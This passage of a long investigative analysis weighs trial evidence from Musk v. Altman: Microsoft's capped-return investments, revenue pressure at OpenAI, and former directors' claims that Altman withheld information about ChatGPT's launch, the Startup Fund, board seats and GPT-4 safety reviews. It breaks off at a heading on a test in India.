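OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft's first investment followed in July. By 2024, some departing employees said publicly that commercial work had pushed safety aside. The best known was Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X on the 17th that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

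Leike claimed that products had gained priority and that safety work had suffered as a result. The lawsuit produced much more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

Most of that evidence comes from Microsoft's files, which the court released in January 2026, 20 months after Leike's post. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reviewed more than 200 documents and cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers also wrote their own history of the investments, and Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes long passages of it. The lawyers mix short quotations from Microsoft's papers with their own argument, and the two need to be kept apart.

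### Why Microsoft invested

Microsoft began as a sponsor, giving OpenAI cheap computing power from 2016 in return for publicity, but OpenAI's needs outgrew the arrangement. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers for the Dota 2 project. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI took the work to Google. By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning as merely a source of chips.

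Scott changed his mind when he examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training AI models. In June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that this had made him "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as an explanation of "why I want us to do this". The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), was released as exhibit DX0680 in the antitrust case against Google, not through Musk's lawsuit. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in his deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead.

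Hood noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it computing power than from the investment itself. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, said in recorded testimony played for the jury that Microsoft's total revenue from its relationship with OpenAI was about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

These records show that Microsoft wanted to catch up with Google and sell cloud computing. Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion but that the company invested only $1 billion at first, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". If those words come from a 2019 Microsoft document, they are the most direct evidence that Microsoft meant its investment to change OpenAI's behaviour, but the passage Heath printed does not identify the document or its author. The lawyers also argued that this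 was "in direct contravention" of the nonprofit's principles.

One Microsoft executive, Scott, did see a conflict between OpenAI's purpose and its plans for a commercial venture. In March 2018, after Altman shared those plans, Scott asked in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is exhibit 1 to Alexandra Eynon's declaration, filed with Musk's opposition to Microsoft's request to end the case. Scott was guessing at the donors' intentions and had no first-hand knowledge of what they had agreed.

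### What a return of 20 times means

OpenAI called its new company "capped-profit". Investors would receive profits up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In July 2019 OpenAI said its first backers could earn up to 100 times their money, but it declined to disclose Microsoft's limit (Fortune, 2019). Musk's lawyers say Microsoft had asked OpenAI to leave its limit out of the announcement.

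The January 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the limits for all three large investments and cites the exhibits that support them. The multiples and totals below are calculated from its figures.

| Investment | Amount | Limit on Microsoft's return | Multiple | Exhibit to Eynon's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | 25 |
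| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | 34 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first | 41 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 | |

Heath's heading gives the limit on the first $1 billion as $500 billion. That number comes from Scott's November 2018 message to Nadella describing the planned structure, and it appears to be the limit then proposed for all investors combined. The lawyers' text just below the heading gives Microsoft's limit as 2,000% of its investment, which is the same $20 billion.

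A $1 billion investment would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach $20 billion in ten years, or about 16% a year to reach it in 20. Until Microsoft had received the full $20 billion, it would gain from additional profit just as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap could therefore do little to reduce commercial pressure in OpenAI's early years, when the company was far from paying out that much. The cap also did not cover what OpenAI paid Microsoft for computing.

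In an email of 14 July 2019, Hood wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The sentence contains no dollar figure, so she may have meant either Microsoft's own limit or the much higher one for all investors. GeekWire gives the email's date and recipients but no exhibit number.

A high limit on returns can be reasonable for a risky investment. If Microsoft had thought it had a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the limit and would otherwise lose everything, it would have expected, on average, only to get its money back. Nadella made a similar point when he testified on 11 May 2026. Musk's lawyer showed him a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board, which showed a return of $92 billion on $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily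 have been zero, according to GeekWire.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the $92 billion a target, and GeekWire calls it a projection. It equals the sum of the three limits, so the memo may have set out the most Microsoft could receive rather than what its executives expected. Even that maximum was temporary, since four annual increases of 20% would raise the $60 billion limit to about $124 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring removed the limits and left Microsoft with 27% of a company valued at $500 billion, a stake worth about $135 billion.

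Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Musk testified the early investments had not troubled him because Microsoft's returns were capped. Under cross-examination, he said that whether a cap mattered "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution*.

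### The unannounced investment and the revenue target

In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's second investment, Altman emailed the company's executives that he hoped to earn them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The email shows what Altman thought Microsoft wanted to hear. But people say such things when courting investors, and the email does not show that OpenAI changed any research plan.

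The deal closed in March 2021 for up to $2 billion, but Microsoft did not disclose it until January 2023. Until then, outsiders judging OpenAI's independence knew of only a third of the money Microsoft had committed. The agreements also gave Microsoft wider rights to sell products based on OpenAI's work. Musk's lawyers say these rights covered any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI.

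The strongest evidence of revenue pressure inside OpenAI comes from 2022. Murati, then a vice president in charge of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire, which read the transcript of her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach that figure to justify a further investment of as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the same thing. OpenAI then hired more salespeople and expanded its business for corporate customers.

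Musk's lawyers state as a fact that "Microsoft told Altman" about this condition, but Murati's evidence of what Nadella and Scott demanded is second-hand, and no published message from either man sets the condition. She did hear first-hand what Altman told his staff, and her notes support her account. That matters more for Leike's claim, because OpenAI's employees spent 2022 working towards a revenue target that Altman had described as essential, whether or not Microsoft had set it.

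### Nadella and the paid ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022. Musk's lawyers wrote that Nadella "urged" Altman to release a paid version and "persistently checked" on progress. Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft's Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth* quotes the text messages at length, and they are milder than the lawyers' description.

In mid-January 2023 Nadella asked when Altman expected to start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity and delivering a bad user experience", and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that he would think about it but that "getting this in place sooner is best". Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers had signed up. Altman answered that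 legal issues had delayed the launch. He said 6 million people were using ChatGPT each day, which was all OpenAI could handle, and that it had turned away 50 million more. The subscription went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month.

Nadella clearly wanted OpenAI to charge soon, but Altman had chosen a date before asking for his view. The exchange is also weak evidence about whether revenue displaced safety, because the public already had the product. Charging for it raised money and eased the shortage of computers. Neither man mentioned a safety test that the paid launch might cut short.

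### The 2022 messages about open-source rivals

OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does". The model would be roughly as capable as GPT-3 and run on an ordinary person's computer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, published the passage and traced it to *Musk v. Altman*, but didn't give an exhibit number.

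Altman told the board he thought the release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Someone worried about safety could defend the first reason, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The second is hard to reconcile with the founders' promise to open-source technology for the public's benefit, because it treats openness as a way to keep competitors out. The plan seems to have come to nothing at the time, since OpenAI did not release another language model for people to run themselves until August 2025.

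Sutskever and Murati discussed the same rival, Stability, by text that year. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and was not doing enough "to really hurt stability". Murati wanted OpenAI to get its technology to as many developers as possible so that it could set standards and keep its lead. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks "at any cost" because Stability was about to release a similar one, and said that this was "not in line at all with my motivations". Heath reproduced the messages, also without an exhibit number.

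In the exchange, OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to hurt a competitor, and the executive in charge of partnerships objected to the haste. Neither raised the risks of the model itself in the lines that Heath printed. The exchange does not fit a simple division between scientists who cared about safety and executives who cared about the market.

Altman also hoped to limit rivals' access to money. In October 2022 OpenAI's leaders were arguing about Reid Hoffman, an early investor and board member who had co-founded a competing laboratory, Inflection. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to fund competitors. These messages, written at the time, are good evidence that before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's leaders were thinking like people running a company in a competitive market.

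### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify in May 2026. She had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, on a team that prepared for the effects of AGI. She testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI disbanded her team and the Superalignment team in 2024, and she said about half of her own team left the company.

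She worked on a different team from Leike, and her first-hand account supports his. But it is an impression of a culture, which is harder to check than a date or a message. She gave one specific example of a safety failure, Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent.

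Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI, though she added that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had signed up for. She also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The comparison weakens Musk's credibility on safety, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI's own standards fell, because they could have fallen and still been higher than xAI's.

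### The argument that OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI's defence is that it would have had no advanced research to make safe without commercial income. It told the court that donations alone could not pay for its mission. The size of Microsoft's first investment supports this, since it was about seven and a half times all the donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. Microsoft also refused to supply the 10,000 servers in 2017, which shows how little a sponsor would give without a commercial return. In the argument over Hoffman, Altman recalled that Hoffman had backed OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would".

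Six years before Leike's post, Karpathy, an AI researcher who supported raising money, warned OpenAI's founders of much the same trade-off. In the January 2018 email that proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, he also wrote that becoming a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product from scratch "would steal focus". The Verge lists the email as trial exhibit 749.

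In 2019 OpenAI told Fortune that it had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology to Microsoft, and that it would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. Yet the agreement it signed that month committed it to giving Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to one model, though OpenAI may have kept the right to choose which. OpenAI could not open-source that model during the year.

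The need for money is a good answer to Musk, who had himself looked for ways to raise it. It is a weaker answer to Leike, who objected to how OpenAI's leaders divided attention between products and safety once they had revenue, not to the revenue itself. A company that needs investors can still decide how many people and computers to give its safety teams.

### From commercial pressure to harm

Musk inferred from OpenAI's profit motive that the company was unsafe. He testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that when Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that the company could not be safe because it sought a profit.

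A specific decision, such as a manager shortening a test to meet a sales date or moving safety researchers onto a product, would be evidence that revenue displaced safety. Figures for safety staff and computing power over several years would also help, since product teams can grow much faster than safety teams without the safety teams shrinking. The published Microsoft messages concern prices, licences, competitors and returns, and contain no such evidence. OpenAI's closure of two safety teams is closer to what Leike described, but the company could have moved their work elsewhere, and it still publishes model evaluations and a safety framework.

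Leike's claim that products gained priority therefore has good support. Murati's notes recorded the revenue target at the time, and Campbell confirmed the change in culture under oath. Leike's claim that safety suffered rests mainly on Campbell's impressions and on the release in India. Most of Microsoft's records on OpenAI's commercial plans end in early 2023, more than a year before Leike resigned, so they show how the pressure built but not how OpenAI's leaders treated his team in its final months.

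## What the board was told: ChatGPT's launch, the Startup Fund and the attempts to remove directors

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to fire Altman, but its outside directors relied on him for most of what they knew about the company. When the board fired him in November 2023, it told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2024) wrote that because the board gave no examples, Altman looked like a man wronged by "a bunch of clumsy amateurs". Toner gave some examples six months later, and she and several colleagues then testified under oath about the same events in the lawsuit.

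### Toner's interview and OpenAI's reply

On 28 May 2024 Toner appeared on The TED AI Show, a podcast. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright. Three of her examples concerned the board's own affairs:

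- Nobody told the board about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Meanwhile he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- After she co-wrote a research paper that displeased him, he began "lying to other board members" to push her off the board.

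She also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She accused him of a direct lie only in the last of the three examples above. In the other two, she accused him of saying nothing about ChatGPT, and of keeping quiet about the fund while calling himself independent.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the board that replaced Toner's, replied for OpenAI. He said the company was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, had reviewed the firing and concluded that the old board had not acted out of worry about unsafe products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. As Transformer pointed out, he did not address any of Toner's specific claims. The reasons WilmerHale ruled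 out also did not include statements to the board, which Toner was complaining about.

Taylor and Larry Summers, a former Harvard president who had joined the board with him, soon went further in The Economist. They wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. This is first-hand evidence of how Altman treated the new board, but neither man had sat on the old one.

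McCauley testified that she had doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Musk's lawyer showed the jury texts that Altman, Nadella and Taylor exchanged the weekend after the firing about who should join the new board. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

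### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner repeated her claim about ChatGPT in a 2025 deposition, which the jury watched on 6 May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she said she had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. It did not surprise her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

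McCauley supported her. In the deposition excerpts that Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release was one of the incidents behind the firing. She answered, "Yes." The question was leading, but McCauley was a director and knew whether anyone had told her.

Zilis, who was also on the board in 2022, testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT could be launched "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* places her remark in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release, which could suggest that the directors knew of it beforehand. The longer account by Robertson and colleagues shows that she was complaining about the lack of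 notice.

Zilis is a weaker witness than McCauley because of her close ties to Musk, whose lawyers represented her at the trial. Some of her answers on the stand differed from her deposition, and she said she now recalled messages she had not remembered then. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, remarked that Zilis's "long-lost memories have since been recovered". But McCauley's answer does not depend on Zilis's.

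Toner's claim therefore belongs in the second category, because another person with first-hand knowledge supported it under oath. However, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as managers, so "the board" can only mean the directors from outside the company, and each of them can speak only for herself. An email from late 2022 in which a director complained about the launch would move the claim into the first category, but no such email accompanied the testimony about the launch.

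Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Neither Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered his testimony live for The Verge, nor WIRED reports him saying whether he told the board about ChatGPT. His defenders have argued that the launch seemed too small to mention. Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and built it on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

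There is good evidence that people inside OpenAI saw the launch this way. Willison (2023) quoted a report in The Atlantic that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice that ChatGPT had come out. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. Toner's own deposition also helps Altman. She said OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4, a much more powerful model, to the board in the summer of 2022, so the directors had seen the company's most important technology months before the public saw ChatGPT.

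This makes it unlikely that Altman was hiding the launch. But his defenders accept that the outside directors heard nothing, and their argument is about how much that mattered. Toner cited the launch as one example of a habit, and a single innocent oversight does not show whether the habit existed.

### The Startup Fund

OpenAI's website said the Startup Fund had money from Microsoft and other partners but none from OpenAI itself. Toner testified in her deposition that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He then emailed the board, including Altman, to ask about the fund's structure. In the exchange that followed, Toner said, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund, as she understood it.

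At first the directors worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, who might never share in the benefit of the engineers' time and expertise that OpenAI was giving to the fund's companies. Once the directors knew about Altman's role, they also worried that he had not disclosed his connection to the fund. He held his board seat as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

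Toner knew of the dinner only second-hand, but she was on the board that received D'Angelo's emails. Heath printed her description of them but not the emails themselves. The emails would be the best evidence, because they would show what D'Angelo asked, what Altman answered and when.

Altman agrees that the fund was in his name. In February 2024, three months before Toner's interview, OpenAI said it had wanted to start quickly and that putting the fund in his name was the easiest way, given the company's structure. It said the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. He gave up control of the fund that April. At the trial, according to Lopatto and Field, he said he had "temporarily held the gp position". The GP, or general partner, controls an investment fund and usually receives a share of its profits. He said he was the only executive without shares in OpenAI, and that there would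 have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else had held the position. His explanation is compatible with OpenAI's, but it is more specific and came two years later.

He also testified that he never received any money from the fund. If so, he did not profit from it, but he could still have had a financial interest, since a person can have a right to future profits before any arrive. His testimony also doesn't address Toner's main complaint, because a director can have a duty to tell the board about an arrangement even if it is harmless and temporary.

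Altman's cross-examination showed how many other interests he had to disclose. He testified that he owned nearly $2 billion of Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, and $600 million of the payments company Stripe. He has also invested in Reddit and the chipmaker Cerebras, and all four companies have deals with OpenAI, according to WIRED. In his deposition he said that OpenAI had "not yet done business with Helion" but planned to if Helion's technology proved itself. At trial he confirmed that the companies had signed an agreement in 2024 that would let OpenAI buy Helion's energy. Both statements can be true if "done business" means buying electricity, but someone who heard only the first would not have guessed that a contract existed. Zilis testified that the proposed Helion deal had worried her because it seemed to come from nowhere and bet heavily on an unproven technology.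 Altman said he recuses himself from deals between companies in which he has an interest and leaves the decisions to their boards.

Toner's claim about the fund has two parts. The first, that Altman owned it, is undisputed because he and OpenAI have both acknowledged it. The second, that he did not tell the board, falls mainly in the third category, since Toner said it on a podcast and then repeated it under oath. TechCrunch reports that McCauley described directors' concerns about potential conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed. This partly supports Toner's account, but the report does not mention the fund.

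Field and Lopatto (2026), in the same live coverage for The Verge, probably overstated the testimony when they summarised it as saying that the fund was the primary reason for the firing. Toner told the jury that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), and the fund was not among the six incidents that McCauley confirmed.

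### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner published a paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to its competitor Anthropic. It came out while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner said in her interview that the paper's substance had nothing to do with the firing. She cared instead about how Altman responded in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to dismiss him.

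According to Field and Lopatto, Toner testified in her deposition that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner resign. Toner said that director denied ever suggesting it. The director was McCauley, who agreed in her own deposition that one of the incidents behind Altman's firing was his "misrepresentation" that she had said Toner should obviously leave the board.

McCauley knows first-hand what she said about Toner, but she knows about the conversation between Altman and Sutskever only from what others told her. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had discussed asking Toner to leave. Sutskever said he had discussed it at least with Altman but did not remember the specifics.

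Sutskever's next admission helps Altman. Asked whether he had supported removing Toner, he answered, "At least at one point, I expressed support." He had found her paper a strange thing for her to write, and thought that publishing it as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate". So support for removing Toner did not depend on a false story about McCauley, since Sutskever, who was about to help fire Altman, had reached a similar view of the paper.

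It would have been wrong to invent a colleague's support for removing Toner, even though wanting her removed was legitimate. The board had six members at the time, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Without Toner, those three would have outnumbered the other two, so a false report of McCauley's opinion could have changed who controlled the company.

McCauley was the person best placed to know her own view, and her denial under oath that she held the one attributed to her puts that half of the claim in the second category. The other half, that Altman told Sutskever she held it, has weaker support because the directors' accounts of that conversation appear to trace back to Sutskever. The testimony supports the conclusion that the directors believed Altman had lied about McCauley's intention, and that her denial gave them good reason to. That is somewhat weaker than TechCrunch's flat statement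 that he "lied". Altman might have misread something McCauley said, or Sutskever might have misunderstood Altman. A text or email from that week could rule out these explanations.

### What the depositions added

Toner's deposition also covered three episodes she had left out of her interview. They add to her account of a chief executive who tried to shape the board that supervised him, but most of the evidence for them is her own testimony.

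In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo had too great a conflict of interest and seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already agreed that a conflict would become unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models to compete with OpenAI's, and Quora only used other companies' models. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

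Toner then persuaded Altman by phone that someone should first raise the problem with D'Angelo, and Altman said he would. She later learned that he had either never had the conversation or had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

Toner received the emails, so she knows the thread first-hand, and her account would be easy to check against it. Her explanation of the motive is an inference. The reason given for removing D'Angelo changed as soon as she challenged it, which supports her explanation. Altman had also been more lenient towards Reid Hoffman. In October 2022, after Hoffman co-founded a direct competitor, Altman wrote to colleagues that Hoffman was "generally a good board member". But Hoffman had left the board by April 2023, and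 OpenAI's leaders may have become stricter. Many companies would hesitate to share secret plans with a director who buys from their competitors.

In the second episode, the board considered four people who work on AI safety as possible new directors: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had been "dragging his feet", and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. She recalled that Altman's own candidates generally had "more of a commercial startup background".

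McCauley confirmed that the board had failed to add a safety expert and that this "exacerbated our concerns", so the deadlock itself belongs in the second category. But when the lawyer asked her about Altman's "foot-dragging", she described a process that had not worked and did not say whose fault it was. The charge that he stalled therefore rests on Toner's account. Altman may also have honestly thought that the board needed more business experience, and a deadlock requires both sides to hold out.

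The third episode involved Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's election campaign while still expecting him to "come back onto the board". Hurd had left Congress in January 2021, and Toner's words show that he had already been a director, though Heath describes him as a congressman in talks to join. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that the donation seemed very inappropriate, and he did not make it.

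Toner said the idea showed "total disregard for the board's independence". A director who owed much of his campaign money to the chief executive would have found it hard to supervise him. But Altman told the directors what he had in mind and gave way when they objected. Toner also speculated that Altman might have discussed the donation with Hurd beforehand.

These claims do not quite fit the third category, repetition under oath, because Toner had not made them in the interview. But all except the one about the deadlock depend on a single witness, as claims in that category do.

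### The defence of Altman

Altman told the jury that the firing came as a complete shock and that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, he said. This account of poor communication fits the ChatGPT launch well but the dispute over Toner's seat less well, because McCauley denies saying anything like what was attributed to her.

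Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman at length about his honesty. Altman said he was sure he had not told the truth at times in his life, but he denied lying to advance his business interests. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. These general denials do not contradict the former directors on any particular event.

Texts from the days after the firing complicate Altman's complaint that the board had no explanation to give. Murati wrote to him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", as The Verge (2026) reports. Her message is evidence from the time that the board already had a list of reasons and did not make one up later. It does not show that the reasons were sound, or that anyone had given them to Altman.

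The directors handled the firing poorly by almost every account, including those of people who shared their concerns. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Lopatto reports that Nadella called it "amateur city". Murati, who had her own complaints about Altman, said the directors had not followed a trustworthy process. Toner acknowledged under questioning that the directors had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to tell his side, or looked at either man's personnel file. In her interview, she had said the directors kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine them if he had known.

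The directors' failure to hear Altman's side matters for some claims, such as the one about what he had said about McCauley. If they had asked Altman and Sutskever about it together, they might have learned whether it was a lie or a misunderstanding. The failure does not affect the claims about ChatGPT and the fund, because the directors already knew that nobody had told them.

Toner and McCauley also had reasons to present their decision favourably. Both lost their seats, and much of the technology industry blamed them for nearly destroying OpenAI. They were not fully independent of each other, since they had discussed Altman together for weeks before the vote and published a joint article in The Economist in the same week as Toner's interview. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to a possible bias towards Anthropic. Toner testified that a merger with Anthropic, which the directors discussed after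 the firing, was "an option worth considering".

In her testimony, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" that included lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. These statements show that she shared Toner's judgement, but they are too general to confirm any one event.

Any motive the directors had to justify firing Altman matters most for claims that depend on their interpretation, such as why he wanted D'Angelo gone. It matters less for ChatGPT's launch, because Altman's side has argued only that the launch was unimportant. D'Angelo could do the most to settle the remaining questions, because he wrote the emails about the fund and has less reason than Toner or McCauley to defend the firing. He voted for it but kept his board seat and continued working with Altman.

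## Safety reviews of GPT-4: what insiders alleged and what witnesses said under oath

Toner's most serious claim in her May 2024 interview was that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, leaving the directors unable to judge how well those processes worked. She gave no dates and named no model. Of everything the former directors told the press, this comes closest to an insider's warning of danger, because the nonprofit board was supposed to be able to stop OpenAI from releasing something harmful.

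In her 2025 deposition, McCauley confirmed six incidents as reasons for firing Altman. Three concerned safety reviews of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. In questions that Heath published, the lawyer described Altman as claiming that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, failing to disclose that a test of the model went ahead in India without a review, and misreporting the legal department's view on whether a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a review. The evidence for these three incidents differs a good deal, though some coverage of the trial conflates them.

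### The Deployment Safety Board

All three incidents involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, although witnesses and reporters often call both "the board".

Altman had suggested a similar check before OpenAI existed. In an October 2015 email, which The Verge listed as trial exhibit 7, he proposed to Musk that the two of them start a "Safety Board", possibly adding three more members later. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned a bylaw requiring the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and he wanted to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts.

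People who build a product usually want to release it, so the DSB was meant to require someone else's agreement first. It could work only if both companies submitted everything they were supposed to, and OpenAI's directors could rely on it only if they were told accurately what it had decided. The former directors complained that these two conditions were not always met.

The published testimony does not cover who sat on the DSB, how it reached decisions, or how large a change to a model had to be to need approval. The Verge's list of exhibits includes no DSB charter, minutes or decisions, but it only runs to 1 May 2026, five days before jurors heard the main testimony about the DSB.

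Even a completed review did not prove that a model was safe. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that nobody had a clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping a review broke the rules, but how much protection was lost depends on how good the reviews were at that point.

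### The three enhancements to GPT-4

In the earliest of the three dated incidents, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, dates his statement to "winter 2022". This must mean the winter that began in late 2022, shortly before GPT-4's public release, because OpenAI first demonstrated the model to the directors that summer.

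In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer asked whether Altman's "representation" that the DSB had approved all three was one of the incidents behind the firing. She answered, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer is good evidence that the directors held the statement against him, but weaker evidence that it was false, because she did not say what the DSB had decided or how she knew. The lawyer also used the neutral word "representation" here, although he said "misrepresentation" when he asked about two of the other incidents.

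Musk's lawyers also questioned McCauley about a Wall Street Journal article on the firing from 28 March 2025, very probably the excerpt from Hagey's book, so she was not working from memory alone. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers kept the article from the jury, along with the parts of McCauley's testimony that quoted it. She ruled that they were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. No witness at the trial had written the article. McCauley knew why she had voted to fire Altman, but a "yes" to a lawyer's list is weaker evidence than an account in her own words would have been, especially if she had recently read a similar list in the press.

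The DSB's record of its decisions would settle whether Altman's statement was true. It would also show what the enhancements were and whether the DSB had rejected the other two or not yet reached them. Altman may have been careless or badly briefed if they were still awaiting a decision, but his statement would be much harder to explain as a mistake if the DSB had rejected them. It is unclear whether OpenAI released either of the two without approval.

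Of the three incidents, this one matches Toner's interview most closely, because it is the only one in which Altman allegedly told the directors something false about a review. It also has the least public evidence to support it.

### The test in India

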